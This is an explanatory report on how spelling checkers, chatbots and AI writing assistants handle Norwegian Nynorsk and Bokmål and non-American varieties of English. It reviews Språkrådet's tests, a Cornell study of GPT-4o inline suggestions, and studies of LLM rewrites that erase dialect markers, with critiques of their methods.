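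| IntoWords | Vitec; reading and writing aid | 0 | Tested through its grammar function |
| Skoleskrift | Karin Ohlis AB; app for Apple devices | 1 | Behaved much like Pages |
| Korrektoren | Lingtechapps; unreleased proofreading tool | 1 | Had the best overall score in both standards and no false markings in Bokmål |

None of the seven checkers met the legal requirement as the council reads it. Each found between about 35 and 65 percent of the planted errors in Bokmål and between about 40 and 70 percent in Nynorsk. They were best at catching misspelled and wrongly inflected words. They rarely flagged compounds wrongly split in two, and none caught a misplaced comma or a wrong preposition. The council acknowledges that prepositions are not strictly part of official spelling, so missing those errors would not by itself break the law.

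The clearest disadvantage for Nynorsk was in the suggestions. On average, about 80 percent of markings in Bokmål came with at least one correct alternative, compared with 65 percent in Nynorsk. All three big programs scored lower overall in Nynorsk, and the gap was especially large for Docs and Word. The four newcomers were much more even, with two scoring higher in Nynorsk and one scoring the same in both.

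False markings, however, were more common in Bokmål. The seven products marked an average of 10 percent of the traps in Bokmål and 6 percent in Nynorsk. In Bokmål they made 21 false markings and suggested a more conventional form for 14 of them. Docs made seven of those 14 suggestions. It marked about 30 percent of the traps in both standards.

Språkrådet says Docs steers writers toward a norm more than the other programs do. It adds that many of the alternatives Docs suggested in the Nynorsk text were Bokmål, but its own count is three out of nine. All three were suggested for correct Nynorsk words, which none of the other six products did. There is therefore stronger evidence that Docs pushes writers toward conventional spelling than that it pushes them from Nynorsk to Bokmål.

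Between June and the latest test, Word went from five false markings in Nynorsk to none, and Docs went from 18 to about 30 percent of the traps in Bokmål. These changes may not mean much, because the texts were new each time and may have been easier or harder. The council itself puts little weight on such comparisons.

Skoleskrift was the only product tested whose autocorrect staff could not turn off, so they had to watch each word to see whether it changed. They never worked out when the app would replace a word and when it would only underline it. A child is unlikely to work this out either, and when the app replaces a word, there is no red line to prompt the child to ask a teacher.

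### Why the smallest developer did best

Torbjørn Nordgård at Lingtechapps developed Korrektoren, and the council attributes Korrektoren's lead to his dedicated effort. He contacted the council in 2025 with questions that came up during development. He plans to sell the tool as a plug-in to professional users.

Incentives may explain this. People will pay for a Norwegian proofreading tool only if it is good at Norwegian. In Word, Pages and Docs, the Norwegian checker is a small part of a product that schools buy for other reasons, and Noregs Mållag made a similar complaint in 2021. Before it tested Korrektoren, Språkrådet had already written that better Nynorsk checking was probably more a question of priorities and resources than of technical difficulty.

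Korrektoren could tell "og" ("and") from "å" ("to"), which sound alike in everyday speech. Both are in every word list, so a checker has to analyse the sentence to see which one belongs. Korrektoren was the only product that caught this error in Nynorsk, although Word and Docs also caught it in Bokmål. The mistake is so familiar that Hagen and Lane deliberately made it in the title of *Det er fort gjort og skrive feil*, their paper on an earlier grammar checker.

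Nordgård's contact with the council may have given him a small advantage, since the people who answered his questions also wrote the test. But he was asking about the rules of official Norwegian, which programs are legally expected to follow, and the three large companies also had meetings and received detailed written feedback. The test version had obvious faults, such as requiring a capital letter after every line break and running some suggestions together without spaces. Korrektoren was still unreleased in mid-June 2026, and the council included it mainly to show the large companies what is possible.

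### How the score treats traps

The council's overall score gives a weight of 0.6 to the share of errors found, 0.25 to the share of markings with a correct suggestion and 0.15 to the share of traps avoided:

score = 0.6 × errors found + 0.25 × correct suggestions + 0.15 × traps avoided

A checker that found every error and always offered a correct suggestion, but also marked every trap, would score 0.6 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.85. That is far above the best result of the June 2025 round, the 0.66 that Docs achieved in Bokmål, even though the checker would flag every uncommon spelling that a pupil is entitled to use.

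Something similar happened on a smaller scale with the real programs. In June 2025, Docs had the highest Nynorsk score of the three programs, 0.55, although it marked more than half as many words as there were traps. Pages avoided 91 percent of the traps and scored 0.50. If all three parts of the score had counted equally, Pages and Docs would have nearly tied, at about 0.60 and 0.58.

Språkrådet has two reasons for its weights. Most people think a spelling checker is there to find mistakes, and the trap result is a little uncertain because it includes markings of words that were not traps. These are fair reasons for weighting an overall grade this way, but they fit less well with the council's strict reading of the law, which forbids false markings as firmly as missed errors.

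The two failures also affect pupils differently. When a checker misses an error, the text stays as the pupil wrote it, and a teacher may still catch the mistake. But a pupil who sees a correct word marked as wrong may believe the checker and stop using the word. Anyone judging whether a checker is safe for an unusual but correct style should therefore look at the trap result by itself.

The traps also test each word separately, whereas Norwegian writers are expected to stick to one choice throughout a text. Someone who writes "sola" ("the sun") in Bokmål should not switch to "solen" halfway through. In 2025 the council tested whether the programs could detect such inconsistency, and none seemed able to. A checker with this ability could learn which permitted forms a writer prefers and help keep the text consistent, without nudging everyone toward the same forms.

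### Is machine learning to blame?

Some users believe that spelling checkers have been marking unusual but correct words more often in recent years. According to Språkrådet, this could be a sign that the companies now use machine learning, so that their programs accept words based on how often they appear in some collection of text. A checker might then change "hoppa" ("jumped") to "hoppet" in Bokmål because "hoppet" is more common, though both are correct.

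The explanation is plausible, but the tests can't confirm it. A simple word list that lacked "jassfestival" could produce the same marking and would probably lead to the same suggestion, the common spelling. The 14 conventional suggestions in Bokmål in March 2026 would be expected under either explanation.

Researchers could separate the theories by putting the same rare form into many sentences with the same grammar but different subject matter. A checker with a gap in its word list should mark the form every time, whereas a statistical model might accept "jass" next to the name of a famous saxophonist and mark it elsewhere. Researchers could also test several hundred pairs of equally correct forms, all in the program's dictionary, to see whether it wrongly marks rarer forms more often.

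Testing the users' impression that things have got worse would require running the same text through old and new versions of a program. The council changes its texts each round, partly because it gave the first set to the companies, so its results can't provide this comparison. The Bokmål grammar checker in Microsoft's Office XP would be a useful older version to test. Hagen and Lane describe how the University of Oslo and the Finnish company Lingsoft developed it, writing all the rules specifically for Norwegian. If a checker with handwritten rules accepts forms that the current Word marks, that would support the users. The simplest solution would be for Microsoft, Apple and Google to explain what determines which forms their checkers mark.

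### Nynorsk from chatbots

Chatbots definitely use machine learning. For *Språket i KI-genererte tekster* (2025), Språkrådet had four of them write Norwegian texts in April and May 2025. Three were commercial products: ChatGPT with the GPT-4.5 model, Microsoft Copilot, and Le Chat from the French company Mistral. The fourth, NorMistral, comes from the University of Oslo, whose researchers further trained an existing multilingual model on Norwegian text.

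Each commercial chatbot wrote ten factual texts and ten short stories in each standard. NorMistral wrote five factual texts and eight stories in each. The prompts were short, for example a request for a long story in "correct Nynorsk" about Matias, who fells trees with his father and uncle. Six experienced editors marked the errors in a total of 68,635 words, and two of them then rechecked everything to make the decisions consistent. The table gives the errors per 100 words.

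| Chatbot | All errors, Bokmål | All errors, Nynorsk | Grammatical errors, Bokmål | Grammatical errors, Nynorsk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.48 | 2.61 | 0.38 | 1.23 |
| Copilot | 1.28 | 2.35 | 0.08 | 1.21 |
| Le Chat | 2.23 | 3.36 | 0.62 | 1.96 |
| NorMistral | 1.35 | 2.27 | 0.14 | 0.81 |

All four chatbots made more errors in Nynorsk, and each difference was statistically significant. Apart from Le Chat's generally poor results, most differences between chatbots were not significant, so the table doesn't reliably show which of the other three is best.

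Copilot's results show most clearly that the gap comes from grammar. Copilot made about as many punctuation and other technical errors in Nynorsk as in Bokmål, and about as many errors of logic and phrasing. But it made 1.21 grammatical errors per 100 words in Nynorsk, about 15 times its rate of 0.08 in Bokmål. The ratio is so high mainly because Copilot made only about eight grammatical errors in all its Bokmål texts, so two or three more would have lowered it considerably.

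The grammatical category includes Bokmål words in Nynorsk texts, such as "dukkene" ("the dolls"), which the editors marked in a Nynorsk story by NorMistral. It also includes switching between two permitted forms, a lesser fault that Nynorsk gives writers many opportunities to commit. Some of the difference therefore reflects how much choice Nynorsk allows, and the published rates don't separate these switches from real lapses into Bokmål.

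NorMistral had the lowest rate of grammatical errors in Nynorsk, which suggests that training on Norwegian text helps with grammar. But that rate was still almost six times its rate in Bokmål, and the model made more errors of logic and phrasing in Nynorsk than any of the commercial chatbots. Its developers had also given it much less training in following instructions.

ChatGPT's Nynorsk seems to have been improving. In a smaller test in October 2024, the council found two to three formal errors per 320-word page in Bokmål and about eight in Nynorsk. The 2025 results, counting only technical and grammatical errors, come to about three per page in Bokmål and between five and six in Nynorsk. All these models are old by late-2026 standards, so the figures are weak evidence of how well a current chatbot writes Nynorsk.

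Nynorsk can also cost more to process. Language models divide text into pieces called tokens, and many companies charge by the token. Eliassen (2026), in *Dyrere å bruke KI på nynorsk enn bokmål*, reports that the same text can take over 6 percent more tokens in Nynorsk than in Bokmål. This difference doesn't mean that the model writes Nynorsk worse.

The council's two chatbot tests covered writing from scratch. Neither measured what happens to correct Nynorsk when a user asks a chatbot to improve it. The council does cite a 2025 trial by Totaltekst, a Norwegian language agency, which found ChatGPT unreliable as a copy-editor. A chatbot that slips into Bokmål in its own stories might still leave "skule" unchanged in a user's letter, or it might change every "skule" to "skole". Both spellings are correct Nynorsk, so an editor who only counted errors would not notice the change.

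## Inline suggestions and Indian writers

Inline suggestions leave no earlier wording to compare with the final text, so researchers can detect their effect only by comparing people who had them with similar people who did not. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) reports such a comparison, made at Cornell University with writers in India and the United States.

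### Four groups and four short texts

The 118 participants, 60 Indians and 58 Americans, came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. All had lived in their own country since birth. In a short questionnaire about ten personal values, including tradition and conformity, the two groups' answers differed significantly on eight. 36 Indians and 29 Americans were randomly assigned to write with suggestions, and 24 Indians and 29 Americans to write without them.

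Each participant wrote four texts in English, each at least 50 words long. Three were about a favourite food, a favourite celebrity or public figure, and a favourite festival or holiday. The fourth was an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. The topics are based on the psychologist Geert Hofstede's model of culture as an onion. The first three cover the outer layers, which are visible things such as food, heroes and rituals. The email was meant to reach the core, which consists of values that people may not know they hold.

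The suggestions came from GPT-4o, OpenAI's latest model at the time. When a participant stopped typing for a tenth of a second, the software requested a continuation of up to ten words from the model, which arrived about half a second later. Participants pressed Tab to accept the suggestion, and pressed Escape or kept typing to dismiss it. The software recorded how long each text took to write and which suggestions the participant saw, accepted and rejected.

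The researchers gave GPT-4o the topic but did not ask for American content. In a trial beforehand, the model behaved the same with or without the instruction "Give American suggestions". It started with Western suggestions and switched to Indian ones once the text gave it some Indian context.

### Who accepted more and who saved time

Participants saw 12,015 suggestions and accepted 12.3 percent of them. They dismissed more than two thirds of the rest within half a second, probably without reading them. The table gives the averages per text.

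| Measure | Indian participants | American participants |
|---|---|---|
| Time without suggestions | 278 seconds | 232 seconds |
| Time with suggestions | 180 seconds | 161 seconds |
| Suggestions accepted | 25% | 19% |
| Share of the finished text that came from suggestions | 53% | 42% |
| Texts in which the writer changed an accepted suggestion | 63.5% | 59.4% |

The acceptance rates in the table are higher than 12.3 percent because each text counts equally in them, and people who accept many suggestions probably finish sooner and see fewer suggestions.

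Suggestions cut writing time by 35 percent in India and about 30 percent in the United States, a difference that was not statistically significant. Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless conclude that Americans benefited more, because words written per second divided by the number of suggestions accepted was lower for Indians. But accepting more suggestions lowers this score even when writing speed and time saved are the same. If two people write equally fast and one accepts two suggestions while the other accepts four, the second person's score is half the first's.

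The evidence that Indians had to edit more is also weak. The researchers drew 100 random samples of the texts and tested the results as if each sample were a separate observation. With enough samples, this method can make almost any gap look statistically significant. The percentages typically varied by four to five points from sample to sample, about as much as the gap between the countries, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

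### How the essays converged

To measure how similar two essays were, the researchers used an OpenAI embedding model, which turns a text into a list of 3,072 numbers. Texts with similar content and wording get similar lists. For two lists *a* and *b*, the cosine similarity is

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

where the top multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom adjusts for the lists' overall size. The similarity is 1 if the lists point in exactly the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated.

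The researchers compared every Indian essay with every American essay on the same topic. The average similarity was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them, a rise of a little under half a standard deviation. Essays from the same country also became more alike, but by a smaller amount. The significance tests treat thousands of pairs as independent, even though each essay appears in dozens of them, so the size of the rise is more informative than its very small p-value.

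In a second test, the researchers trained a simple statistical classifier to guess from an essay's embedding whether its writer was Indian or American. It was right 90.6 percent of the time for essays written without suggestions and 83.5 percent for those written with them. For the emails alone, accuracy fell from 82.9 percent to 60 percent. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right 55 percent of the time, since 36 of the 65 people who received suggestions were Indian. The email result is more telling because a request for leave doesn't have to mention anything Indian, but it rests on only 65 emails with suggestions and 53 without.

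Improvements in Indian writers' grammar can't explain much of the convergence. The researchers checked for errors with LanguageTool, an open-source grammar checker, after switching off its spelling rules, which marked Indian names as mistakes. With the suggestions, errors fell by a similar amount in both countries, and the fall among Indians was not statistically significant.

### Which group moved

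If Indian and American essays become more alike, either group's writing may have changed, or both. Agarwal and colleagues therefore compared essays by Indians who had suggestions with essays by Americans who did not, and then did the reverse. Similarity was 0.22 standard deviations higher when only the Indians had suggestions, and 0.12 higher when only the Americans did, than when neither group had them. Suggestions therefore moved Indian writing toward unaided American writing more than they moved American writing toward unaided Indian writing.

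The researchers also measured how varied the vocabulary was by dividing the number of different words in each essay by the total number of words. "The biryani is good and the raita is good" has nine words, six of them different, and scores 0.67. Without suggestions, Indians scored lower than Americans. With suggestions, the Indian scores rose toward the American scores, which did not change, and the difference was no longer significant.

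The direction of the shift is plausible but not firmly established. Both rises in similarity are small, and Agarwal and colleagues do not test whether one is reliably larger than the other. Indians also took more of their text from the model, so they would have moved further even if GPT-4o's style were equally far from both groups' writing. The researchers reply that greater reliance on AI is itself a cultural difference and should not be removed from the analysis. That is fair if the question is what happens to Indian writing in practice, but it doesn't show how American the suggestions were. A more varied vocabulary is also not distinctively American.

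### Foods, festivals and celebrities

GPT-4o's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for a favourite food and Christmas for a festival. Few Indians seem to have changed their choice as a result. Three of the 36 with suggestions wrote about sushi, compared with none of the 24 without. Five of the 36 and three of the 24 chose Christmas, almost the same proportion.

According to the paper's list of names, 13 of the 24 Indians without suggestions (54 percent) chose an Indian public figure, compared with 23 of the 36 with suggestions (64 percent). The paper reports the second share as 44 percent, apparently because it counts the 16 different Indian names on the list instead of the people who chose them. Five people, for example, chose the actor Shah Rukh Khan. The first celebrity the model suggested was almost always Western, but no Indian participant wrote about that person.

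The stronger evidence is in how people described Indian festivals and food. Without suggestions, one participant wrote about worshipping the goddess Lakshmi with the family at Diwali and lighting earthen lamps. A Diwali essay written with suggestions also mentioned lamps, but it described "family gatherings and joyous celebrations" and left out the goddess. One participant without suggestions wrote about cooking biryani in the Malabar style, with nutmeg, and serving it with raita, lemon pickle and date chutney. Another, with suggestions, liked it for its "rich flavors and spices". In two essays on Onam, Kerala's harvest festival, the writer without suggestions used the local word "onakkodi" for the new clothes people wear that day, while the writer with suggestions used "traditional attire".

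The suggestions also favoured certain sentence forms. The most common sequences included "because of his" and "known for his" for public figures and "finds you well" for the email. A sentence that begins "my favorite food is biryani because of its" has to continue with a quality such as flavour. The unaided writer also began with general reasons, saying that biryani tastes good and is easy to prepare, but then discussed the Malabar style and its ingredients.

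These examples come from different writers, and differences between them may explain some of the contrast. The examples also don't all show the same effect. An unaided essay on the harvest festival of Pongal mentions "drawing colours on the grounds", whereas one written with suggestions uses the proper word, "kolams". The printed examples include no emails, and the researchers did not count Indian English phrases such as "do the needful", so the study can't show which features of the emails disappeared.

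### A choice that leaves no trace

One of the Diwali essays shows how a suggestion can change a text without changing its subject. The participant typed "My favorite festival is Di" and accepted a suggestion that completed the name and added "because of". The essay then mentions lights and sweets. The writer chose Diwali but may not have chosen the reason given for liking it. If the writer had been about to mention Lakshmi, neither the essay nor the log would show it, because the log contains the words the writer accepted, not the ones they would have written instead.

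Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, studied this moment more closely. They had 19 people in the United States and Britain write about whether social media is good for society, with inline suggestions from a GPT-3-based model that the researchers had told to take one side. Right afterwards, each person watched a replay of their session and explained what they had been thinking.

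Many of the writers paused to work out their next sentence, saw a suggestion appear, and started judging it instead of composing their own. One said, "I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." People often accepted a suggestion because they broadly agreed with it or liked its polish, even when they would not have written it themselves. They then added their own examples or changed a few words, but usually kept the idea. Most felt in full control because they could always edit or delete the text, though they could not choose which ideas the model showed them.

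Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 logged sessions from an earlier experiment on the same question. The odds that a topic, such as addiction, appeared in a person's essay were 3.97 times as high if the person had seen at least one suggestion on it. In text that people had typed themselves, the odds were 1.65 times as high. These ratios probably overstate the influence, because a person who is already writing about addiction will get suggestions about addiction. The experiment's random assignment gives better evidence that the suggestions themselves changed what people wrote. People were assigned a positive assistant, a critical one or none, and the topics in their essays followed the assistant's slant.

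The same sequence could occur with wording, although opinions about social media differ from dialect and the model's slant was deliberate. Once the employee in Pune has judged "let me know if you have any questions" acceptable, they have no reason to keep looking for "do the needful".

### Does the result still hold?

GPT-4o was already an old model by late 2026, and a newer one might pick up a writer's background sooner or start from a less American default. About 85 percent of the Indian participants had a degree, and Agarwal and colleagues suspect that people on Prolific know American culture better than most Indians do, which would make the measured effect too small. The payment may have made it too large, because everyone received a flat two dollars and could earn it faster by accepting suggestions. A person writing to a real boss might be more careful.

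The closest follow-up, *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026), used the same model. In it, 73 Indians and 76 Americans each completed two writing tasks adapted from the Cornell experiment. Suggestions again made up much more of the Indian texts (44 percent) than the American ones (18 percent). Indians accepted 10 percent of suggestions and Americans 5 percent, but both groups modified them at similar rates, which is another reason to doubt the earlier finding about editing. Because everyone had suggestions, the study could not retest whether they make Indian writing more American.

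The study's main purpose was to test a warning. Before writing, some participants saw a chart of GPT-4o's answers to questions about values, such as the importance of family and religion. Suggestions made up 24 percent of their text, compared with 36 percent for people who saw no chart, and their essays were less alike. When participants first answered the same questions about themselves, the chart did not significantly reduce their reliance on suggestions, and their essays were on average slightly more alike than those of people who saw no chart. Such a warning may help, but its effect seems to depend on details that a software company could easily get wrong.

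Little is known about whether the effects last after people stop using the tool. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), Williams-Ceci and colleagues ran two experiments with 2,582 people in total and surveyed them after they had written with slanted suggestions. Participants' stated attitudes had moved toward the position promoted in the suggestions. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. An influence on opinions can therefore outlast the writing task, at least briefly. The Cornell experiment didn't have participants write again without suggestions, so it can't show whether effects on style also last.

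The best evidence on newer models and another country comes from whole drafts instead of inline suggestions. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026), Sakai, Shoda and colleagues had 86 Japanese and 89 American employees write three emails in their own language to an imagined boss. They wrote the first alone and could edit an AI draft for each of the other two. One draft was direct, and the other was full of apologies and softened requests. The researchers chose these drafts from the output of GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

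Writing alone, the Japanese participants used more apologies and other softening expressions than the Americans. Japanese participants who started from the direct draft used 3.70 fewer of these expressions per 100 words than in the emails they wrote alone, while Americans who started from the apologetic draft used 4.90 more. Drafts that matched a group's usual style changed its average by about half an expression or less. AI can therefore also move Americans away from American norms if the draft follows another group's norms.

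Part of this result follows from how much of the drafts participants kept. On average, 87 to 95 percent of each finished email was the model's text. Anyone who keeps that much of a draft will end up close to it, and the people whose own style was furthest from it will have moved the most. The researchers had also picked the pairs of drafts with the greatest contrast, and they analysed only people who had asked for both drafts, which excluded more than a third of the Americans.

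The three models' drafts also varied with the language of the request, with 10.48 softening expressions per 100 words for requests in Japanese and 7.75 for requests in English. A Japanese employee who asks in Japanese therefore tends to start with a draft somewhat closer to Japanese habits. An Indian who writes in English gives the model no such signal. In the Cornell experiment, GPT-4o switched to Indian suggestions only after the writer had typed something recognizably Indian, and a request for two weeks' leave may never include anything like that.

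## Rewriting Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English

A chatbot that rewrites a finished email has more text to work from than a tool that makes inline suggestions. If the draft says "kindly do the needful", the writer probably uses Indian English, and the model could keep to that variety. Navneet and colleagues, the source of the rewritten request in the Pune example, tested whether language models do this.

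The researchers collected 1,490 emails, social media posts and news articles: 601 Indian, 261 Singaporean, 89 Nigerian and, for comparison, 539 American. They also listed 108 markers of Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English, such as "prepone" and the Singaporean particle "lah", which makes a statement more or less assertive. Software found 624 instances of these markers in the texts.

Five openly available models then rewrote each of the 1,490 texts under three prompts, producing 22,350 rewrites. The basic prompt was to make the text "more professional & grammatically correct". The neutral prompt was to improve clarity and grammar, and the preservation prompt added an instruction to preserve "cultural voice & regional expressions". The models had 7 to 8 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted in training, which made them far smaller than the leading commercial chatbots. One of them, DeepHat,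 was a cybersecurity model, which few people would use to edit an email.

### Two measures

The Identity Erasure Rate (IER) is the share of a text's markers that the rewrite removes:

IER = (markers in the original − markers in the rewrite) / markers in the original

"Kindly do the needful and revert back" contains three markers: "kindly", "do the needful" and "revert back". If the rewrite keeps only "revert back", the rate is (3 − 1) / 3, or 0.67. "Please complete the task and respond promptly" keeps none of them and has a rate of 1. The formula compares totals, so replacing one marker with another doesn't change the rate. A rewrite that dropped "kindly" but added "Respected Sir" would still contain three markers and have a rate of zero.

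The Semantic Preservation Score (SPS) is meant to show whether a rewrite keeps the original meaning. It is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original and the rewrite, the same calculation the Cornell researchers used to compare essays. An unchanged text scores 1. Embeddings also partly reflect wording, so a rewrite can score slightly below 1 without any change in meaning.

### Politeness goes first

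Under the basic prompt, the five models together removed just over half of all the markers they encountered.

| Kind of marker | Example | Instances in the texts | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness and social position | "Respected Sir" | 198 | 71.5% |
| Grammar | "discuss about" | 166 | 56.3% |
| Vocabulary | "prepone" | 260 | 37.1% |
| All markers | | 624 | 53.1% |

Navneet and colleagues had predicted this order from politeness theory, which studies how people protect each other's dignity when they ask for something or disagree. "Respected Sir" shows how the writer sees their relationship with the reader but adds nothing to the request, so a model meant to preserve content can leave it out. It can also drop "lah" without leaving a gap in the sentence, but if it drops "chope", Singaporean English for reserving a seat, it has to find another verb.

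A simpler possible explanation is that the prompt asked for a more professional tone and correct grammar, which could have led models to change forms of address and phrases like "discuss about". It didn't ask for different vocabulary. The published breakdown by kind of marker covers only this prompt, so it can't separate the two explanations. A breakdown for the neutral prompt, which doesn't mention professionalism, would help.

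The models often changed "kindly" to "please", a close substitute that would lose some of the deference in the Pune email. In *KINDLY as a polite request mitigator and more in Kenyan English usage*, Buregeya and Otiso report that writers of Kenyan English freely use both words together, and that "kindly" can stand without a verb, as in "I'm appealing to you, kindly". "Please" does not replace it neatly there.

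### Why the headline figure is so low

The paper's headline figure is an average erasure rate of 10.26 percent across all models and prompts, which is hard to reconcile with the 53.1 percent in the table. The prompts explain little of the difference, because the average under the basic prompt alone was 11.56 percent.

The likely explanation is that the average includes texts that had no markers to lose. Navneet and colleagues write that they chose only texts with at least one marker and that the rate leaves out any text without one. But their tables give a sample of 1,490 texts per model, which is all of them, and those texts contain only 624 markers. Even without the American texts, 951 remain, so at least 327 of those had no marker.

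If two out of ten texts contain markers and each loses half of them, the average loss is 50 percent among those two texts, but 10 percent across all ten if the other eight count as zero. A similar calculation would reconcile the study's figures if about 325 of its texts contained markers, with nearly two in each. The 53.1 percent figure is therefore more useful for someone whose email contains Indian English phrases.

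The study's results mostly describe Indian English, because it accounts for 63 percent of the non-American texts, Nigerian English accounts for only 9 percent, and the results do not separate the varieties. Two of the email collections came from the American energy company Enron and from Hillary Clinton's archive. If these emails served only as American comparisons, they provide no evidence of how models rewrite Indian or Nigerian work emails. If the researchers classified some of them as Indian because they contained "kindly", their writers may well have been American.

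### The model that kept the most markers

Mistral-7B had the highest average erasure rate under the basic prompt, 20.5 percent, and Qwen3-8B had the lowest, 3.5 percent. If texts without markers lowered both averages by the same proportion, Mistral removed around 90 percent of markers and Qwen3 about 15 percent. Navneet and colleagues suggest that Qwen3's training probably included more varieties of English.

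However, Qwen3 also had the lowest similarity score, 0.589, while Mistral had the highest, 0.857. Across all five models, the lower the erasure rate, the lower the similarity score. If Qwen3 had erased less because it left more of each text alone, its similarity score should have been high. It evidently kept the listed phrases but changed much of the rest.

One possible cause is that a small model adds comments on its edits or quotes the original before rewriting it. The quoted markers would count as preserved even if the new version lacked them, and the extra text would lower the similarity score. The published figures can't confirm this, but they give little reason to recommend Qwen3 to someone who wants to keep their own phrasing.

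Navneet and colleagues call the conflict between cultural identity and clarity a myth. They calculate that raising the erasure rate from zero to 20 percent would only lower the expected similarity score from 0.748 to 0.730. That calculation apparently includes texts without markers, so it is weak evidence. The comparison of prompts is more persuasive. When the same models received the preservation prompt, they kept more markers and their average similarity score rose slightly, from 0.742 to 0.755. This makes sense, since a model that changes less of a text tends to keep more of its style and meaning.

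### Asking a model to preserve the writer's voice

The preservation prompt lowered the average erasure rate from 11.56 to 8.21 percent, a reduction of 29 percent. Texts without markers don't affect this relative reduction, because they count as zero under every prompt and so lower both averages by the same proportion. The models removed 53.1 percent of markers under the basic prompt, so with the same reduction they would still remove about 38 percent.

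The neutral prompt alone accounted for two thirds of the improvement, lowering the rate to 9.34 percent. Adding a request to preserve cultural voice and regional expressions accounted for the remaining third.

Some of the surviving markers may also have lost their function, which Navneet and colleagues call false preservation. In their example, the model keeps "kindly", but the word now expresses ordinary politeness instead of respect for a superior. This could happen if a model changed "Respected Sir, kindly approve my leave" to "Hi Raj, kindly approve my leave". The marker count would still include "kindly", although the sentence no longer sounds deferential.

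In Mistral's rewrites, the preservation prompt reduced outright removal by 19 percent, but false preservation rose from 8 to 23 percent. If these figures are all percentage points of the same total, most of what the prompt saved from removal was falsely preserved by the researchers' standard.

But it is hard to tell whether "kindly" has lost its force without asking people who use it. A manager in Pune might find "Hi Raj, kindly approve my leave" disrespectful or perfectly normal. The researchers checked their marker counts against existing annotated texts and against the judgment of another language model, which agreed 89 percent of the time. They acknowledge that they did not have speakers of Indian, Singaporean or Nigerian English judge the rewrites.

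### Two trial fixes

Navneet and colleagues also tried two technical remedies. In one, software tagged each listed marker in the original and constrained the model to copy the tagged words into its rewrite. On 200 texts, this reduced the erasure rate by 47 percent and kept similarity scores within 2 percent of the baseline. The reduction is encouraging but puzzlingly small, because a rule that always copied the tagged words should have prevented nearly all the losses.

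The other remedy leaves the model alone and selects among its answers. The model produces five rewrites, and the software picks the one with the highest value of

similarity score − 0.3 × erasure rate

Suppose one rewrite has a similarity score of 0.85 but drops two of three markers. Its value is 0.85 − 0.3 × 0.67, or 0.65. Another scores 0.80 for similarity and drops one marker, so its value is 0.70 and the software chooses it. This method reduced the erasure rate by 31 percent. It can't help if all five rewrites drop the same phrase, and producing five takes more computing power than producing one.

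Both remedies relied on the same list of 108 markers that the researchers used to measure success. The list covers three national varieties, so it must leave out many expressions. The remedies don't protect those expressions, and the researchers' measure doesn't count their loss.

Software could try to find markers that no one has listed. Asoro and Osunade (2025), in *Development of a Nigerian English classification model*, built a classifier of this kind for essay grading at the University of Ibadan. In a sample essay, it recognized "longthroat", meaning greed, and "brideprice", but it also labelled "Fanta" as Nigerian English. If the copying method relied on this classifier, mislabelling "Fanta" would do no harm, since the rewrite should keep that word anyway. But if the classifier mistook a misspelling for a Nigerian word, the model would have to copy the error.

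### What is known about commercial models

Navneet and colleagues did not test commercial models but expect them to behave similarly because developers train them in similar ways. Two other studies offer some evidence, although neither addressed quite the same question.

In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 reply to around 50 informal messages in each of ten varieties of English. They counted how often ten typical features of each variety appeared in the messages and the replies. The replies retained 16 percent of the Indian features (down from 73 to 12), 13 percent of the Nigerian features (from 44 to between five and six) and 3 percent of the Singaporean features (from 40 to one), compared with 78 percent for American English.

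These percentages exaggerate the gap somewhat. The features counted for American English included everyday grammar, such as the "-s" in "that helps", which almost any English reply will contain. A reply in American English also doesn't alter what the other person wrote. But the results do suggest that a dialect's words survive more easily than its grammar even when nobody asks for an edit, though often the model was repeating a word from the message.

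Unlike the rewriting study, this one asked native speakers to judge the replies. They rated replies to the eight other varieties 25 percent worse for demeaning content and 9 percent worse for comprehension than replies to standard American and British English. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are old models by late 2026, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current chatbots.

Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces*, had a commercial model edit 450 essays by learners of English from nine first-language backgrounds, including Hindi. They asked GPT-4o to guess each writer's first language from the essay before and after editing. They hid names, places and non-English words so that GPT-4o had to rely mainly on how the essays were written.

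| Version of the essays | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Original | 88.9% |
| Minimal corrections by an automatic system | 84.2% |
| Grammar correction by GPT-4o mini | 64.9% |
| Rewriting by GPT-4o mini | 28.7% |

Random guessing would have been right about 10 percent of the time. The minimal corrections fixed the grammar and spelling but left most of the clues in place, so the larger drops came mainly from changes that were not needed to correct the text. Instructions to preserve the original meaning and tone in the full rewrite did little to preserve the clues.

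One Hindi speaker repeatedly began sentences with "As we know", which Uluslu and colleagues consider consistent with descriptions of Indian English. The phrase remained after both kinds of correction. The full rewrite reduced the repetition and replaced other phrases, and GPT-4o then misidentified the writer's first language as Chinese.

A learner's first language is not the same as a national variety of English, and many of the clues were real mistakes. Still, the comparison gives a practical reason to ask for corrections instead of a rewrite. The choice of product may also matter. When Sakai and colleagues generated work emails with three newer models, GPT-5.5 apologized less and softened fewer requests than Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, in both English and Japanese.

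### Does "professional" mean American?

A defender of these tools could say that they made the changes users asked for. Someone who asks for a more professional email may well want "do the needful" removed, especially if the reader is a client in Chicago who has never seen the phrase.

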